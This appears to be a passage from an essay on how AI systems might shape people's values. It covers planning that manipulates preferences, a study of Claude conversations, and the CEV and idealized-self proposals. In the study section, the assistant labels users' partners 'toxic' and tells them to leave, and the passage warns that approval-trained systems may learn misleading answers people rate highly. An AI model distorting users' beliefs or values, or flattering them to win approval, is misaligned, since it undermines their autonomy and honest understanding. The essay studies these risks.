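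An assistant that planned only one evening ahead would choose a novel every time, since 6 is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues find that planning over a shorter period helps only partly, because some kinds of influence pay off immediately. They compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim at when a person's values can change, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious definitions allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might have. If the resident would read novels when left alone, this definition rules out both the quiz shows and the poetry.

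### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model rated the conversations. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

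The study mostly measured the risk that a conversation would lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgements that don't fit her own values, or to actions that don't fit them. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

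In the conversations that put value judgements at risk, users typically described a conflict and asked whether they were wrong. Claude then called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative", or told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them.

The researchers looked for signs in the conversations that harm had actually happened, which for value judgements and actions included regret and resentment. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They found no actual distortion of value judgements.

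Looking for regret amounts to testing whether people approve of their new values afterwards, and this misses anyone whose approval comes from the same influence that gave them those values. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose touch with their values without realising it, and that users who feel regret may never report it. Finding no cases is therefore weak evidence that Claude did not change people's values.

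The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had come to hold false beliefs. The share was below average only when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had been distorted, and those signs were often expressions of regret. Users chose whether to give a rating, and the ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. But they suggest that a system trained to win approval might learn to give people misleading answers that they would rate highly.

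The coding rules also exclude most cases in which Claude merely agrees with a value judgement the user has already made. This is sensible, since otherwise nearly every sympathetic reply would count as distortion. But if a man's contempt for his neighbours hardened a little with each agreeable reply, he would probably still count as expressing his own values.

### Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated

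CEV has its own endorsement test. Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. If present-day Fred decides, he gives or withholds approval before the extrapolation. The planter of 1830 could use this test to exclude his occasional pity for the people he enslaves, which he regards as weakness. If an extrapolated Fred decides, the approval comes afterwards, and whatever changed Fred may also have changed his answer.

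Yudkowsky would extrapolate in steps and track the distance from the starting person. Because the AI acts less readily on distant wishes, this partly serves the same purpose as Gandhi's stopping point. But distance measures how hard a wish is to explain, so it doesn't obviously account for an outcome that Gandhi would understand perfectly and detest.

A further safeguard is the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge could only approve or veto the outcome, not change it. After a veto, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another starting procedure, but he thinks they should get only about three attempts, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the outcome would be choosing it themselves.

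The Last Judge decides beforehand, on everyone's behalf, whether to approve the future, and Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have such a veto. He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but others would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to end it. Even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today.

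If he is right, the judge will be horrified by something whether the extrapolation has gone well or badly, so her horror is weak evidence that it has gone badly. Saying no isn't automatically safe either, since in 1800 it would have left slavery in place.

The judge might do better if she also saw how the modelled people reached their views. Someone from 1800 who saw only the weddings might say no, but might hesitate after reading what freed people had written about slavery. The danger is that a very persuasive AI would be telling her the story. She could limit its influence by asking whether anyone had drugged, deceived or exhausted the modelled people, or threatened those who disagreed. She could recognise these faults without sharing the values the people ended up with. But an extrapolation might have none of these faults and still produce a terrible result.

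### Who chooses the better self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, and asks who decides what counts as idealized.

Your present self could decide, but you may be torn about how you want to improve. Letting your present self decide would also make your current opinions about improvement impossible to correct, even if they favoured a method that shut out evidence early on.

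If your idealized self decides which value changes are legitimate, the reasoning is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Too many procedures would also pass this test, because the people they changed would approve of them. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you believe he had helped you see what matters.

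Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because there is no obvious point at which to stop. If ten copies of you examined every step of your reasoning for a thousand years, a hundred copies might still catch something the ten had missed.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. He would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel but insight afterwards. The "knew more" condition doesn't settle whether his extrapolated self should read the novel, because he already knows how it would change him.

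Carlsmith thinks idealized selves are still useful. Different ways of idealizing you might lead to similar values, and even if they didn't, your possible selves might agree on some things. If none of them wants to torture cats, you have a good reason not to. Where they disagree, he thinks you have to decide which to listen to, because no better self has already made that choice for you.

A joint extrapolation makes this harder. A farmer can decide which of his possible selves to trust, but his neighbours may trust very different versions of themselves, and what the AI does will affect them all. If the AI's builder chooses one kind of idealization for the whole town, she makes a decision that the endorsement tests were supposed to leave to the residents.
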